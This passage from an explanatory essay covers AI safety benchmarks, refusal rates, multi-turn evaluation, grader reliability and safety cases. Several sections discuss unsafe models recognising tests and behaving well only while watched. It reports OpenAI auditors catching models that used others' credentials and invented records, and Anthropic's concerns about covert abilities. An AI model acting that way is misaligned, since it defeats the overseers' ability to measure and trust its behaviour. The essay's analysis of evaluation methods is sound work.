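| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The paper reports about 1,150 unrefused requests in the violence category and 120 in the sexual content category, but these figures don't follow from its inputs. After correction, it is still true that refusal rates that look fairly similar can correspond to very different numbers of unrefused requests. But the correction changes which category has the most, so a company that used the published figures would prioritize the wrong one.

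The homework company could use the same formula. If pupils send 50,000 messages a day and one in 10,000 asks about explosives, the assistant gets five such requests a day. At the upper bound of 0.47%, it would give usable instructions about once every six weeks. That estimate is closer to what a school wants to know, but it again assumes that pupils' requests resemble the test requests.

Factoring in the number of users can also change what a result measures. In a demonstration benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers, Yu and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm in one kind of suicide scenario is about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5. Both models gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time, and most of the difference in potential harm comes from the estimate that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The figure could help a health ministry decide which company to contact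 first, but a parent could not use it to judge which model is safer.

A benchmark can overstate the risk in use. OpenAI's agents, for example, ignored warnings more often in a test than in real work. A benchmark's failure rate is therefore not always a lower bound on that risk, although Yu and colleagues suggest treating it as one and adding a safety margin. The margin is still sensible when nobody knows whether the benchmark overstates or understates the risk.

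The reviewers conclude that current benchmarks are "an incomplete and unreliable basis for assessing deployment safety". They would not accept a pass alone as grounds for releasing a model.

### Limits that benchmark makers state themselves

When MLCommons, an industry consortium, published an early version of its safety benchmark in 2024, it warned that the tests had only negative predictive power. They can reveal weaknesses, but a good result shows only that they didn't find any.

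The later version, AILuminate, grades models from "Poor" to "Excellent" in 12 hazard categories. The grades below "Excellent" compare a model with a reference built from small, freely available models. "Good" means the model gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unacceptable responses as the reference, so it doesn't represent a fixed level of safety. "Excellent" requires a rate of unacceptable responses below 0.1%. A model could earn that grade with 11 unacceptable responses on a test of 12,000 prompts, but the 95% upper bound on its true rate would be about 0.15%.

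AILuminate also tests one message at a time. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) points out that several popular benchmarks do this. Cisco recommends manually reviewing any model whose failure rates on single messages and longer conversations differ by more than 15 percentage points. Cisco has a commercial interest in finding such gaps, but a buyer can check for them by running both kinds of test.

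Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) also warns against testing a model only on single messages. In one of its examples, reported by the Indian newspaper Business Standard, a user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative looking for a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation reveals a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore has another AI model play the user and respond to each answer. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

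Under that rule, a model with an independent 1% chance of a bad reply each time will fail 9.6% of ten-reply conversations. Someone who compared that 9.6% with another model's 1% failure rate on single messages might reject the first model even though it was no worse.

Anthropic also objects to judging safety by refusal rates alone, since a model that refuses to discuss suicide leaves a person in crisis without support. For biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding details that would enable harm. A refusal benchmark for those subjects has to grade the content of an answer, which is harder than detecting a refusal.

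The grader then matters more, and it is often another language model. Anthropic warns that such a grader may mark an answer as safe because it includes a disclaimer, even if harmful instructions follow, and recommends checking graders against human experts. Reynolds checked AI graders this way on a benchmark of 18 items about ambiguous instructions. Whether or not the graders could see what each item was meant to elicit, none recognised more than two of the 11 answers that Reynolds had labelled partial successes. Reynolds concludes that the benchmark is useful for diagnosing faults in test items and graders, but says it shouldn't be used to certify models for release, rank companies or give a general safety score.

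Public leaderboards have begun to use some of this advice. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that rewards models for answering harmless requests and for refusing harmful ones, even under common attacks, so a model can no longer come first by refusing everything. The index still combines five evaluations into one number, so a buyer who cares mainly about one kind of failure has to look at the separate results.

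### How a safety case combines evidence

If no single test can support the claim a company needs to make, the company can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The company states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft.

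For the homework assistant, the main claim might be that pupils will very rarely get usable instructions for explosives. One supporting claim is that the assistant seldom gives them, and the refusal benchmark is evidence for that. Another is that the company would notice if it did, because staff read flagged conversations every day. A third is that the company can switch the assistant off within an hour. Readers can then see which claim the benchmark result supports, and what support the main claim would still have if that result were wrong.

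If a safety argument needs all of its supporting claims, it can fail when any one of them does, so doubt about each claim adds to doubt about the whole argument. The plan to switch off the assistant, for instance, is useless if nobody notices the problem. If each of several arguments would be enough by itself, the main claim is false only if all of them fail.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses both. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims, including one that the company has thought of the right threats. The third is that severe, unknown and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Four kinds of evidence support this claim: the company's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Each alone justifies concluding only that such misalignment is "unlikely"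 or "somewhat unlikely", so the company combines them to reach the stronger conclusion.

### Why shared weaknesses matter

Combining evidence helps much less if the same fault can spoil several parts of it. Suppose an unsafe model passes each of two tests with probability 20%, and safe models always pass. If the tests are independent, an unsafe model passes both 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so two passes are 25 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one.

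Now suppose that 15% of unsafe models recognise every test and behave well throughout. For the overall pass rate to remain 20%, the other 85% must pass each test about 5.9% of the time. The chance that an unsafe model passes both tests is

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059² ≈ 15.3%

A safe model is now only about 6.5 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass both tests. Adding more tests of the same kind hardly helps, because the 15% will pass those too.

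| Tests passed | Likelihood ratio favouring safety, independent tests | Same, if 15% of unsafe models recognise every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 125 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 625 | 6.7 |

Three independent tests would satisfy Kaur's cautious regulator, who wanted a ratio of 100, but no number of tests with the shared weakness would be enough. Designers who measure each test separately would not see this difference, because each test's detection rate is 80% in both cases.

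A test that catches fewer unsafe models can then be more useful than another ordinary test. Suppose the company adds a check that catches only half of unsafe models, but catches the same share of those that recognise tests, perhaps because it examines what the model did in real use. Passing this check after two ordinary tests would double the ratio from 6.5 to 13, while passing a third ordinary test would raise it only to 6.7.

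OpenAI acknowledges that a model may recognise its fixed tests and its simulations of real tasks as artificial, which is a weakness of both. It also monitors models during training and internal use, and uses AI auditors that repeatedly change the tasks to look for misbehaviour. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. OpenAI says its decisions draw on all of this evidence, so passing the fixed tests doesn't settle a decision.

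Similarly, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect, and it intends to maintain "parallel lines of argument" that don't all rely on behaviour in tests. But these arguments can share weaknesses. For example, the good record of earlier models and the good test results of current ones both depend on Anthropic's ability to notice misalignment, so a kind of misalignment it can't detect could undermine both.

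### What institutions ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to evaluate their most capable models, but a pass is only part of the evidence they need to judge a model's risks acceptable. They must also gather other information about each serious risk, model how the harm could happen, estimate its likelihood and severity, and keep monitoring after release. They have to define unacceptable levels of risk in advance and leave a safety margin, partly because an evaluation may miss some of what a model can do.

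Salaudeen and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act mentions benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk and so come under stricter rules. A high score on a capability test can count toward placing a model under those rules, but a low score doesn't show that the model is safe to release.

NIST's voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks covers how to define the purpose of a test, run it, and analyse and report the results. It doesn't set a pass mark for releasing a model, so under this guidance a pass supports only the conclusions that the evaluator can justify.

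In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases a long-term aim, because AI models are harder to predict than aircraft or reactors. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines also ask developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that would block a run. Under such a rule, a good test result would be only part of the case for continuing training, though a bad one could stop it. The guidelines do not cover release.

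OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that by November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before public release. The review considers whether all the protections together are enough for what the model can do and access. During training, OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring because it has less evidence about the model's alignment. A test result that is sufficient at one stage may therefore not be enough at the next.

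OpenAI has proposed something similar for the whole industry. Under the proposal, reported in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this. The thresholds would depend partly on how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

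### Whether a safety case can justify anything

Critics object that a company writing a safety case knows which conclusion it wants. It chooses how to divide the claim into parts, which evidence to include and how much weight to give each piece. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's policy for releasing models depends on trusting the company, because the policy calls for a "strong argument" and the company can rewrite it at any time.

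In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger. The people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years, and they treated the work largely as paperwork.

The blogger nostalgebraist made a related complaint about the safety report for Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the blogger strongly doubts that the model was deceptive, but says that little of this doubt comes from the report. Anthropic might well have observed and published the same things if the model had been deceptive, so this evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

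Defenders of safety cases can turn this complaint into a rule for writing them. For every important claim, the company should describe how the claim could be false, what evidence it would then expect to see, and whether it has looked for that evidence. Anthropic's August report does some of this. It discusses whether models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, and whether dangerous behaviour might appear only in situations that nobody has tested. It also includes Claude's review of the argument, which may catch errors of logic, although Claude is not an independent judge of the case for its own safety.

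The other safeguard is independent review by people. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, try to verify or falsify specific safety claims, and report the results publicly. This requires a clearly written claim, such as "below 0.5% on requests of this kind", because an outsider can't look for a counterexample to a claim as vague as "safe". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company has begun giving METR access similar to an employee's and that METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

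Outside review can also fail. The Nimrod inquiry found that the safety case's independent adviser had not done its job properly. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about whether AI evaluators are independent and whether the science is good enough for the work. Evaluators who depend on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it, even if they own no shares in it.

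A review can at least make a disagreement public. Shortly before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automating such research. Because METR had published its estimate, Mowshowitz could challenge that conclusion in detail, although the estimate concerned a slightly different model. But neither METR nor Mowshowitz could overrule Anthropic, and Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies ignore the findings when making decisions.
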